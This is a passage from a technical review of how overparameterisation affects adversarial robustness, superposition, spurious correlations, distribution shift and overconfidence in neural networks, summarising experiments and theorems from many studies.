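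They then attacked every network with five ℓ2 budgets and plotted its error rate against the budget. The largest budgets were 3.0 for the convolutional network, 1.5 for the fully connected one and 0.3 for the residual network. On unaltered images, error did not rise at large widths, contrary to the classical theory of overfitting. In all three architectures, the overparameterised networks had clearly lower error under attack than the small ones. This advantage remained even where extra parameters had stopped improving accuracy on unaltered images.

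AutoAttack gave the same trend. Chen and colleagues also ran the six Indicators of Attack Failure, which are automated checks for known faults in gradient attacks, and found no problems. They repeated the PGD tests with ℓ∞ budgets in an appendix, and the results support the same conclusion.

The AutoAttack result is especially important because the main PGD test may have been weak. That test took 100 steps of size 0.001. If each step changed every pixel by that amount, as the paper's formula implies, no pixel could change by more than 0.1 in total. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that limits the change to an MNIST digit to a length of 2.8, slightly less than the largest budget. If the software instead made the length of each step 0.001, as many ℓ2 attacks do, the length of the total change could not exceed 0.1. AutoAttack avoids this problem because it sets its step sizes automatically.

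The advantage of width can persist after clean accuracy levels off because accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each image is on. A wider network can give the same answers as a narrower one but have a boundary further from the images. Von Berg and colleagues also found that average margins grew with width before levelling off.

This is good evidence against the view that spare parameters alone make a network fragile, at least for small tasks. With 3,000 digits and ten outputs per digit, a network has to match 30,000 numbers, and a single hidden layer of about 40 units has that many parameters. "Overparameterised" here can therefore describe networks that are tiny by modern standards. Chen and colleagues did not vary depth, add label noise or use a large dataset. With 1,000 test images, an error rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small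 differences between neighbouring widths could easily be due to chance.

Their result may not hold for every kind of data either. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments on random inputs, width hardly affected the size of a successful attack.

### Why other studies disagree

Earlier work had reached conflicting conclusions about how network size affects robustness. Fu and Chen (1993) claimed that removing units makes a network less sensitive to small input changes. Madry and colleagues (2018) found that wider networks tend to be more robust under PGD attacks, and Borji (2022) replicated their results. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) argued that robustness may require exponentially more parameters than accuracy on unaltered images does. Ribeiro and Schön (2023) showed that extra parameters can help or hurt the robustness of linear models.

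Chen and colleagues checked their attacks carefully and still agreed with Madry and colleagues, which suggests that failed attacks were not the reason for the disagreement. Differences in what each study measured and how it trained its networks explain more of it.

A less sensitive network is not necessarily less fragile. Removing units may reduce a network's Lipschitz constant, but if it reduces the score lead by the same factor, the guaranteed margin does not change. Fu and Chen's finding is therefore compatible with wider networks having larger margins.

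Training on attacked images changes the comparison further. Adversarial training solves a problem with two parts:

minimise over θ the average of max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)

For each batch of images, an attack such as PGD searches for the worst change δ within the budget, and the optimiser then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images. A popular variant, TRADES, minimises the ordinary loss on unaltered images plus λ times the disagreement between the network's outputs before and after the attack. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the outputs stable under attack.

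Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that with the same λ, wider networks were more accurate on unaltered images but less stable under attack. Robust accuracy depends on both, because an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly and keeps that answer under attack. Suppose a narrow network gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack changes 25 of those answers, which leaves a robust accuracy of 55%. A wider network might get 86 right but lose 33 under attack, which leaves 53%.

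This is a real drawback of width, but it may be avoidable, since λ controls the trade-off and could be raised for wider networks. Training data may also matter, because Bartoldson and colleagues used the same stability weight for every size, and larger networks still did better when trained on millions of new images.

Hassani and Javanmard (2024) found a "curse of overparametrization" in adversarial training for random features regression. In that model, the hidden-layer weights stay random and training adjusts only the output layer, so extra units add random features but do not help the network learn better ones. The result by Bombari and colleagues for models with random hidden features is consistent with this finding. Both results provide little evidence about wide networks that learn their own features.

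### Adversarial training at scale

The standard measure of progress is AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 when no pixel may change by more than 8/255. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note that robust accuracy on this dataset rose from 44 to 71 per cent in six years. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the resources used in training, and found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than standard training. They also had trouble reproducing some leading methods exactly, which suggests that some of the recorded progress depends on small details of the training set-up.

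Bartoldson and colleagues separated the effects of network size and data. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted this formula to the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E does not shrink with either. The other constants come from the fit, and B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The loss is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked images.

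With good synthetic images, the best way to use more computation was to increase the number of parameters (N) and the number of training images (D) at nearly the same rate. A hundred times more computation was best used for about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. Using too much of the computation on network size was wasteful. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59 per cent robust accuracy, almost one point more than an earlier record holder that had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of training computation.

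Their best network classified 73.71 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.68 per cent when the images were unaltered, which was the record in 2024. It trained on 500 million images, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. An attacker could still overturn about a fifth of its correct answers by changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels.

These experiments support the view that small networks limit robustness, since the fitted loss always falls as N rises. But they do not test whether excess capacity is harmful when data are scarce, because the networks saw almost every image only once and had little opportunity to memorise any. Chen and colleagues held the dataset fixed, and their small-scale results count against the claim by Galloway and colleagues that extra capacity causes fragility when the dataset does not grow.

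### Attacked images that people also misread

The scaling formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited data and perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for their best network.

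To see why a limit might exist, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify these images. The three people classified about 64 per cent correctly. Assuming they would also have classified correctly every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted limit.

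The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39 per cent of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. These errors are not blind spots, because people made them too. Without the invalid images, robust accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent for the network and 96.46 per cent for humans.

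The agreement between the two 90 per cent figures is suggestive, but three raters from the same research team are weak evidence of human ability. The human figure is also an upper estimate, because the raters saw only images designed to fool the network, not them. Still, the experiment shows that part of the apparent failure on this benchmark comes from the attacks. A large gap between networks and people remains after correcting for this.

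### Language models of different sizes

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes studies of scaling that found larger language models to be more accurate on ordinary tasks but not consistently more robust.

This is weak evidence about overparameterisation because the capacity measurements of Morris and colleagues suggest that even the largest language models are not overparameterised. The attacks also differ, since an image attack has to stay close to an original picture, while someone who writes a prompt can choose any text. A larger margin around familiar inputs may therefore offer little protection against such prompts.

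It is also unclear whether scaling up adversarial training can fix the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if so much computation cannot make models robust on a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, making general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Work on superposition suggests that some fragility arises because a network's layers have too few dimensions for the features they represent. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions from which the network can still recover each feature. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog".

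In the simplest model, a layer of m numbers stores feature values f_i by adding up directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, so if d is larger than m, some directions must overlap. If every direction has length 1, the network can read feature j by projecting h onto w_j, which gives

w_j · h = f_j + Σ f_i (w_j · w_i), summed over all i other than j

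The sum is interference from the other features. It does little harm on ordinary inputs if features are sparse, meaning that most are zero at any time.

Two features can share one dimension. Suppose a network stores h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are zero or positive, and recovers the first as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). If only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, but if both have the value 1, h is zero and the network detects neither. If each feature is present in one input out of 100, independently, both appear in only one input out of 10,000, so an ordinary test would rarely reveal this failure. However, an attacker who can switch on the second feature can use it to hide the first.

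This trick requires a ReLU. As the features become rarer, the ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variation in both, while every purely linear decoder misses at least half. For larger collections of features, Shi and colleagues report the required width up to constants and logarithms. A single linear decoder that handles every combination of k active features needs a width of nearly k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only about k. A network may therefore pack features tightly if its later layers can undo the interference on typical inputs.

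An attacker makes inputs unusual. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. If one of them has the value 1, it adds 0.1 to the target's reading, and a bias of −0.2 removes this false signal. If an attacker instead raises all 100 by 0.1, the reading rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which overcomes the bias even though the target itself has not changed. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels, but here the small aligned changes add up across features.

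### Toy models with too many features

Elhage and colleagues (2022) first proposed this link between superposition and adversarial examples, using small networks with known features. Gorton and Lewis extended those experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them with a ReLU layer. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, from always to one time in ten. The networks stored more features per dimension as the features became rarer.

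They trained 30 such networks and attacked them with changes of 10 per cent of the average input length, intended to spoil the reconstruction. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. When they repeated the experiment with the attack used by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.99.

The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, as in the one-dimensional example above. Each feature in such a pair interferes with only one other, so an attacker cannot add up many small overlaps. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

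Changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs, which makes networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, since fewer active features leave an attacker fewer routes through the ReLU layer. They also tested the reverse relationship and found that adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. Networks without it had about twice as much interference on average.

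For a real network, they used versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, that other researchers had adversarially trained with different budgets. They couldn't count its features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its internal activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation using a few entries from a large learned list of directions, and its error should be larger when more features are packed together. The errors were smaller on the more robust networks. In the last stage of the network, PGD also raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351.

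The ResNet18 results fit the superposition account but cannot establish that reducing superposition would make a network robust, because they only show what happens to a network's features after it becomes robust. Adversarial training could discourage a network from using the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. The network would then have fewer features to store, and less superposition would be a by-product of its robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot control superposition in real networks.

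### Narrow layers in image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled how much room the network had to represent features by inserting a narrow layer just before the output. They began with a task where the correct answer after an attack is always known. Each input contains separate amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network must compress this evidence into m numbers before choosing a label.

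A version with four classes and two hidden numbers shows how the compression creates errors. Suppose the network receives evidence x₁ to x₄ for the four classes and stores x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. It uses the first number as the score for class 1 and the negative of that number as the score for class 3. It scores classes 2 and 4 in the same way, using the second number.

| | Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Network's answer |
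|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Class 1, correct |
| After the attack | 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Class 2, wrong |
| Another unaltered input | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Class 2, wrong |

The attacker changes each amount by only 0.05, and class 1 still has the most evidence. Half the effect comes from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which seem irrelevant to a choice between classes 1 and 2. An unusual combination of evidence can also cause an error without an attacker, as in the last row.

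In general, if W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the output weights of two classes, the most efficient attack from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The attacks that PGD found matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the compression by setting m equal to k, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the correct answer. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes.

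The formula may also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts and varied how the evidence for different classes was correlated. When the evidence was independent, the networks arranged their features differently and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When it was strongly correlated across all classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 per cent transferred.

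For photographs, they trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with narrow layers of different widths. They then checked whether overlaps between the output weights predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes, leaving out the original class and the target. These are the averages for the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

| Width of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
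|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Giving the networks less room therefore made the attacks follow the overlaps more closely. Clean accuracy also fell sharply, but residual networks with more stable accuracy showed the same trend in overlap.

The effect appeared even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights during training. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This challenges the capacity hypothesis's prediction that stronger regularisation should make networks less fragile. Regularisation kept the boundary away from the data in Tanay and Griffin's linear models, but in these networks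 it may force classes to share directions. However, the correlation describes which way an attack moves the scores, not how small a successful attack can be, so it does not prove that the networks with more weight decay were easier to fool.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for fragility, but not that it is necessary. Their results suggest other causes, because overlaps between classes explain little about attacks on the CIFAR-10 network with ten dimensions for ten classes. Superposition in earlier layers might explain some of what these overlaps don't, but testing this would require identifying the features in those layers.

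Output layers often have more classes than dimensions. ResNet18 distinguishes the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B, a language model, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. A wider layer would reduce the overlap between features if their number stayed the same, but a larger network may also learn more features and use the extra dimensions for them. If so, adding parameters could improve accuracy without making the network more robust, which might be one reason larger language models are not consistently harder to fool.

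## Experiments that vary network size and measure error on shifted data

Inputs can also change without an attacker, and the effect of network size then depends on what has changed:

- A spurious correlation can break, as when a cow appears on a beach. Larger networks do worse if training gives extra weight to rare groups. Under ordinary training, size makes little difference, though larger pretrained networks sometimes do better.
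- The mix or appearance of inputs can change, as when photographs come from a new camera or a later year. Larger networks usually do better, mainly because they are more accurate in general.
- An input can be unlike anything in the training data, such as random static. Networks can give confident answers to such inputs, and the known reasons do not depend on size.

### Worst-group error on faces and birds

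*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses two image tasks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model has to tell blonde hair from other hair, and few of the blonde people are men. In Waterbirds, which consists of bird pictures pasted onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Each task has four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute (gender in CelebA, background in Waterbirds).

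For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer residual network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network and trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random features of its output. To make the models attend to rare groups, they divided each example's loss by p_g, its group's share of the training set:

L(θ; x, y) / p_g

An example from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data then counts 50 times as much as one from a group that makes up half. As the models grew, average test error fell, but worst-group test error rose:

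| Task | Best small model | Models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The best small models still made errors on the training data. The large CelebA networks classified every training photograph correctly but misclassified most new photographs of blond men.

### Memorising the exceptions

Suppose a training set has 1,000 bird photographs, 950 with the usual background and 50 with the opposite one. The background gives the right label for all 950 and none of the 50. The bird's shape gives the right label for 90 per cent of each group, because some birds are hard to see.

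| Rule | Exceptions in training | Average error on new photographs | Error on the minority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the background | 50 | 5% | 100% |
| Use the shape | 100 | 10% | 10% |

A large network can fit all 1,000 photographs with either rule if it memorises the exceptions, using accidental details of each to correct its label. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the fit that needs the least memorisation. In their linear model, each memorised example needs its own large weight, so the squared norm of the weights grows with the number of exceptions. The minimum-norm fit therefore uses the background and memorises 50 photographs. Its average error is lower than the shape rule's, but it fails on the whole minority group.

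A small network can't memorise the exceptions, so its training loss depends on the rule it uses. If the two groups count equally, the background rule has a weighted error of 50 per cent and the shape rule 10 per cent, so training favours shape. Without reweighting, the background rule's error falls to 5 per cent while the shape rule's stays at 10, so even a small network does better by using the background. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that ordinary training gave high worst-group error at every size. In these experiments, extra capacity stopped reweighting from correcting the reliance on spurious features, but it did not create that reliance.

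The researchers tested this account on 3,000 artificial examples, 90 per cent of them in the majority. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent, while very large models levelled off at around 55 per cent. When the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious features with noise, large models had the lowest worst-group error. Larger models did worse only when exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was less noisy than the real one.

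They also proved a result for linear models in an extreme case, where at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the spurious feature is nearly noise-free. A large enough model then misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group, while a model with no spare features for memorising can keep that error below a quarter.

### Larger networks without reweighting

Developers often cannot reweight groups because they do not know which ones matter. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined this situation in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, using several families of image networks and BERT, a language model. They varied depth and width, started some networks from random weights and others from pretrained ones, and trained them until they fitted nearly all the data.

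Larger networks did not have higher worst-group error in any of these comparisons. Size made little difference for networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18 per cent lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers.

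These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because only the reweighted experiments showed harm from size. But they offer limited reassurance, because worst-group error stayed near 50 per cent in the largest models when Pham and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds set-up with random features and ordinary training.

The example with 1,000 photographs suggests why larger pretrained networks might do better. If pretraining made shapes easier to recognise, so that the shape rule was right 97 per cent of the time, a network using that rule would have to memorise 30 exceptions instead of 100, fewer than if it used the background. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation.

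### Proof that fitting every example can rule out invariance

The theorem by Sagawa and colleagues covers one particular solution, the linear classifier with the largest margin. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved a similar limit for any method that fits all the training data with a positive margin. In their model, an example with label y, either +1 or −1, has the form

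x = yμ_c + yθμ_s + noise

Here μ_c is the core signal and μ_s the spurious one, at right angles to it. The number θ lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the environment, such as the hospital that took an X-ray. The training data come from two environments, and the classifier has to work at every value of θ. A linear classifier with weights w has an error rate of

Q((w · μ_c + θ w · μ_s) / (σ‖w‖))

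where σ is the noise level and Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Suppose w · μ_c is 1, w · μ_s is 1.5 and σ‖w‖ is 1. The error rate is 0.6 per cent when θ = 1 but 69 per cent when θ = −1. Whenever the response to the spurious signal is at least as large as the response to the core signal, some environment produces an error rate of 50 per cent or more.

Wald and colleagues proved that for some data, every interpolating method will very probably learn a classifier that relies on a spurious signal. When the data have far more dimensions than examples, a learned classifier behaves like a weighted sum of the training examples. To fit all the examples from one environment with a margin, it has to give them a certain total weight, and because each of them carries the spurious signal, the classifier picks up that signal too. A classifier that fits all the data and ignores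 the spurious signal exists, but no method can reliably identify it from the training data.

The theorem concerns linear models with two environments. In the proof, Wald and colleagues also choose the strengths of the two signals and let the number of dimensions grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. They believe the result extends to non-linear networks but did not prove it. In their simulations with 900 examples, five methods designed to resist spurious correlations beat ordinary training in low dimensions. The advantage faded as the number of dimensions rose and the methods began to fit every example.

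### Simplicity bias

Networks can rely on a fragile feature even when the alternative fits every example, leaving no exceptions to memorise. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. One feature was simple, with high values for one class and low values for the other. The classes alternated in five bands along each of the other 49, so a classifier needed several bends to separate them.

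The networks used only the simple feature. When the researchers shuffled the other 49 features between examples, the predictions did not change, but when they shuffled the simple one, accuracy fell to chance. A network with 2,000 hidden units behaved the same way when the data had 249 complex features alongside the simple one. Networks could learn the complex features, and reached 100 per cent accuracy with them when the simple feature was absent.

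The same thing happened with images that placed a handwritten 0 above a car, or a 1 above a truck. Several large image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Relying on the digit also left the networks open to attack, since a small change to it was enough to fool them. A classifier that used all the features would have had a much larger margin.

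In another version, the simple feature predicted the label only 95 per cent of the time, while every complex feature predicted it perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units reached about 95 per cent test accuracy and still did not use the complex features. They scored at least 98 per cent on the training data, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions.

Extra capacity did not remove this bias, and Shah and colleagues proved that it can persist in an overparameterised network with one hidden layer. It also remained when they combined several networks or used adversarial training. However, they designed these datasets to expose the bias, and they only conjecture that it explains failures on ordinary data.

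### Remedies for spurious correlations

One remedy is to discard most of the majority group. In the example with 1,000 photographs, keeping only 50 from that group leaves 100 in total. The background rule still has 50 exceptions, but the shape rule now has only 10, so the fit that needs the least memorisation uses shape.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 per cent of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1 and 11.3 per cent. With balanced data, making the models larger reduced both worst-group and average error. Adding stronger regularisation to reweighting also lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised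 their average error.

Wald and colleagues proposed a two-stage remedy. They first train a separate classifier for each environment, which may fit its data perfectly. They then learn only two weights for combining the classifiers, too few to memorise exceptions, and require the combined classifier to treat the environments alike. On Waterbirds, they tried to equalise the rate of missed waterbirds across the two backgrounds by penalising the difference. In an ordinary model, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features or more, where the model fitted all the training data. In the two-stage method, it narrowed the gap by an average of 20 per cent at every size.

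All these remedies require someone to label the groups or environments in advance, and finding unlabelled groups is a separate problem. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a remedy is needed. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on data like the training set, as the background rule does in the example. A developer who chooses the model with the best ordinary accuracy may therefore choose the one that relies most on the spurious feature.

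### Changes in the mix or appearance of inputs

For many other shifts, ordinary accuracy is a very good guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to transformers, and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data. They plotted accuracy on a scale that stretches out differences near 100 per cent, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

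| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

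In experiments on CIFAR-10, changing model size, regularisation or optimiser settings moved models along the line relating accuracy on ordinary test data to accuracy on shifted data, but not off it. Longer training and more data of the same kind had the same effect. Larger networks therefore did better on shifted data only by about as much as their ordinary accuracy predicted.

The gain on shifted data can be larger than the gain on ordinary data. Recht and colleagues (2019) found that each extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 came with a gain of about 1.7 points on a newly collected test set. At that rate, a larger network that scores 96 per cent on CIFAR-10 instead of 94 would gain about 3.4 points on the new images.

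Accuracy on ordinary test data does not always predict accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues tested models on breast tissue samples from a hospital not included in training. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on ordinary data scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on these samples. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The link between the two accuracies was also weaker when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images.

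Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause models with better ordinary accuracy to do worse on shifted data. They found that spurious features can also produce this pattern, which is consistent with the opposite trends in average and worst-group error that Sagawa and colleagues observed.

### Theories in which extra parameters help

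Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, explained why such a line might appear. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the rule that connects inputs to labels does not. For example, a model that predicts weight from height might be used in a country where people are taller.

They studied a network with random hidden weights and a trained output layer, on Gaussian inputs and with a linear true rule. Beyond the interpolation threshold and without regularisation, they found that

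shifted error = E₀ + s × ordinary error

where E₀ and the slope s depend on the shift but not on the number of hidden units. For shifts that make the task harder, s is at least 1. Suppose E₀ is 0.02 and s is 1.5. If a wider network reduces ordinary error from 0.20 to 0.10, shifted error falls from 0.32 to 0.17, and the gap between them narrows from 0.12 to 0.07.

Wider networks do better on shifted data because their predictions depend less on the particular training sample and random weights. The benefit also depends on training. When Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the regularisation strength to suit ordinary data, error under severe shifts could still rise with network size over part of the range. This did not happen when they chose the strength using shifted data.

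Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a similar network that fits noisy labels but still predicts almost optimally on ordinary data. When every input receives a random change comparable in size to the input itself, the extra error is at least a constant times

σ²τ(p/m + q)

where σ² is the label noise, τ the strength of the shift, p the number of input dimensions, m the number of hidden units, and q the share of the input's variance that lies in its many minor directions. Widening the network from m = p to m = 10p cuts the first term in the brackets from 1 to 0.1. But q does not shrink with width, so if q is close to 1, the whole expression falls only from 2 to 1.1.

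The theorem requires the number of dimensions, p, to be at least the fourth power of the number of training examples, so 40 examples would need 2.56 million dimensions. The simulations used 40 examples with 40 dimensions, and error on shifted data still fell as the network widened, which suggests that the effect does not depend on this condition. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models also reduced the error, but only marginally for wide networks.

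This theory also explains why the same model can stay accurate under a natural shift but fail under attack. The network stores the noise it has memorised in directions nearly at right angles to most new inputs. A natural shift does not depend on the particular input, so it rarely aligns with those directions, but an attacker can aim for them. Hao and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Hao and Zhang that extra parameters make such models more sensitive to attack. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, but in networks that learned their own features and were trained without added label noise.

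*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies linear models that fit the training data exactly. It finds that extra parameters help under covariate shift when the variance grows in the many minor directions of the data, but not when it grows in the few main directions that carry the signal.

These theories agree with the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues, in which larger models did better once the spurious features were removed. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' model, the true rule depends randomly on all directions of the input, so no single feature is an easy substitute for it. Increasing size becomes risky when such a substitute exists, fits nearly all the training data and fails after the shift.

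### Large pretrained models

Pretraining can move a model off the line that relates ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch on the wildlife camera images, but the same line on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. Whether pretraining helps beyond raising ordinary accuracy therefore depends on the task.

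The pretrained image networks in these 2021 studies were small by the standards of 2026. The 152-layer network has about 60 million parameters, while the largest current models have more than a thousand times as many and train on far more varied data. Sketches or satellite images may be out of distribution for a network trained only on ordinary photographs, but not for one trained on much of the web. If the larger model does better on such images, the reason may be the extra data rather than the extra parameters.

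Memorisation may also matter less during large-scale pretraining, because the largest language models cannot memorise every exception if Morris and colleagues are right about capacity. It could matter again when a developer adapts a large pretrained model to a small dataset and trains until it fits every example. Pham and colleagues trained pretrained networks this far and found no harm from size, but they did not reweight the rare groups.

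### Inputs far from the training data

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise but that good classifiers labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence. One network identified white-noise static as a lion. They made the images by following gradients or by evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters images and keeps the most successful ones. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, the images did not have to resemble any real photograph.

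*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that high confidence far from the data is almost unavoidable in ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the class scores change at constant rates, and the gap between the highest score and the others almost always keeps growing.

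Suppose there are two classes and the lead grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. At a distance of 10, the lead is 5 and the confidence is 99.3 per cent, and at 20 they rise to 10 and 99.995 per cent. A larger network has more regions, but still a finite number, so extra capacity does not prevent confidence from rising this way.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence on images therefore cannot become arbitrarily high. Hein and colleagues also developed a training method, similar to adversarial training, that penalises high confidence far from the data. It greatly reduced that confidence with little effect on ordinary test error.

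Networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has chosen to fool them. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets with shifts such as rotation, noise and sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually moved towards a constant, which was close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For ten equally common classes, that best prediction gives each class a probability of 10 per cent.

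Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a fixed bias. The weights respond mainly to patterns common in the training data, so an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal, which fades further in later layers. The biases then determine most of the output, bringing it close to the best constant prediction.

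This drift can make a model more cautious. The researchers trained models to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so declining is the best constant choice. The model's predictions drift towards that constant when an input is unfamiliar, so it tends to decline.

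These findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues' proof concerns inputs scaled to extreme values, where even a weak response grows large. A rotated or noisy photograph keeps its pixels within the normal range but lacks the features the network responds to. Nguyen and colleagues found their images by searching for a strong response, and Kang and colleagues report that the pattern they observed does not hold for adversarial inputs.

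Low confidence can therefore help flag unfamiliar inputs, but it is a poor warning that a spurious correlation no longer holds. A photograph of a waterbird on land still has a familiar background, which can strongly favor the wrong label. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks stayed just as confident when every complex feature contradicted the simple one.

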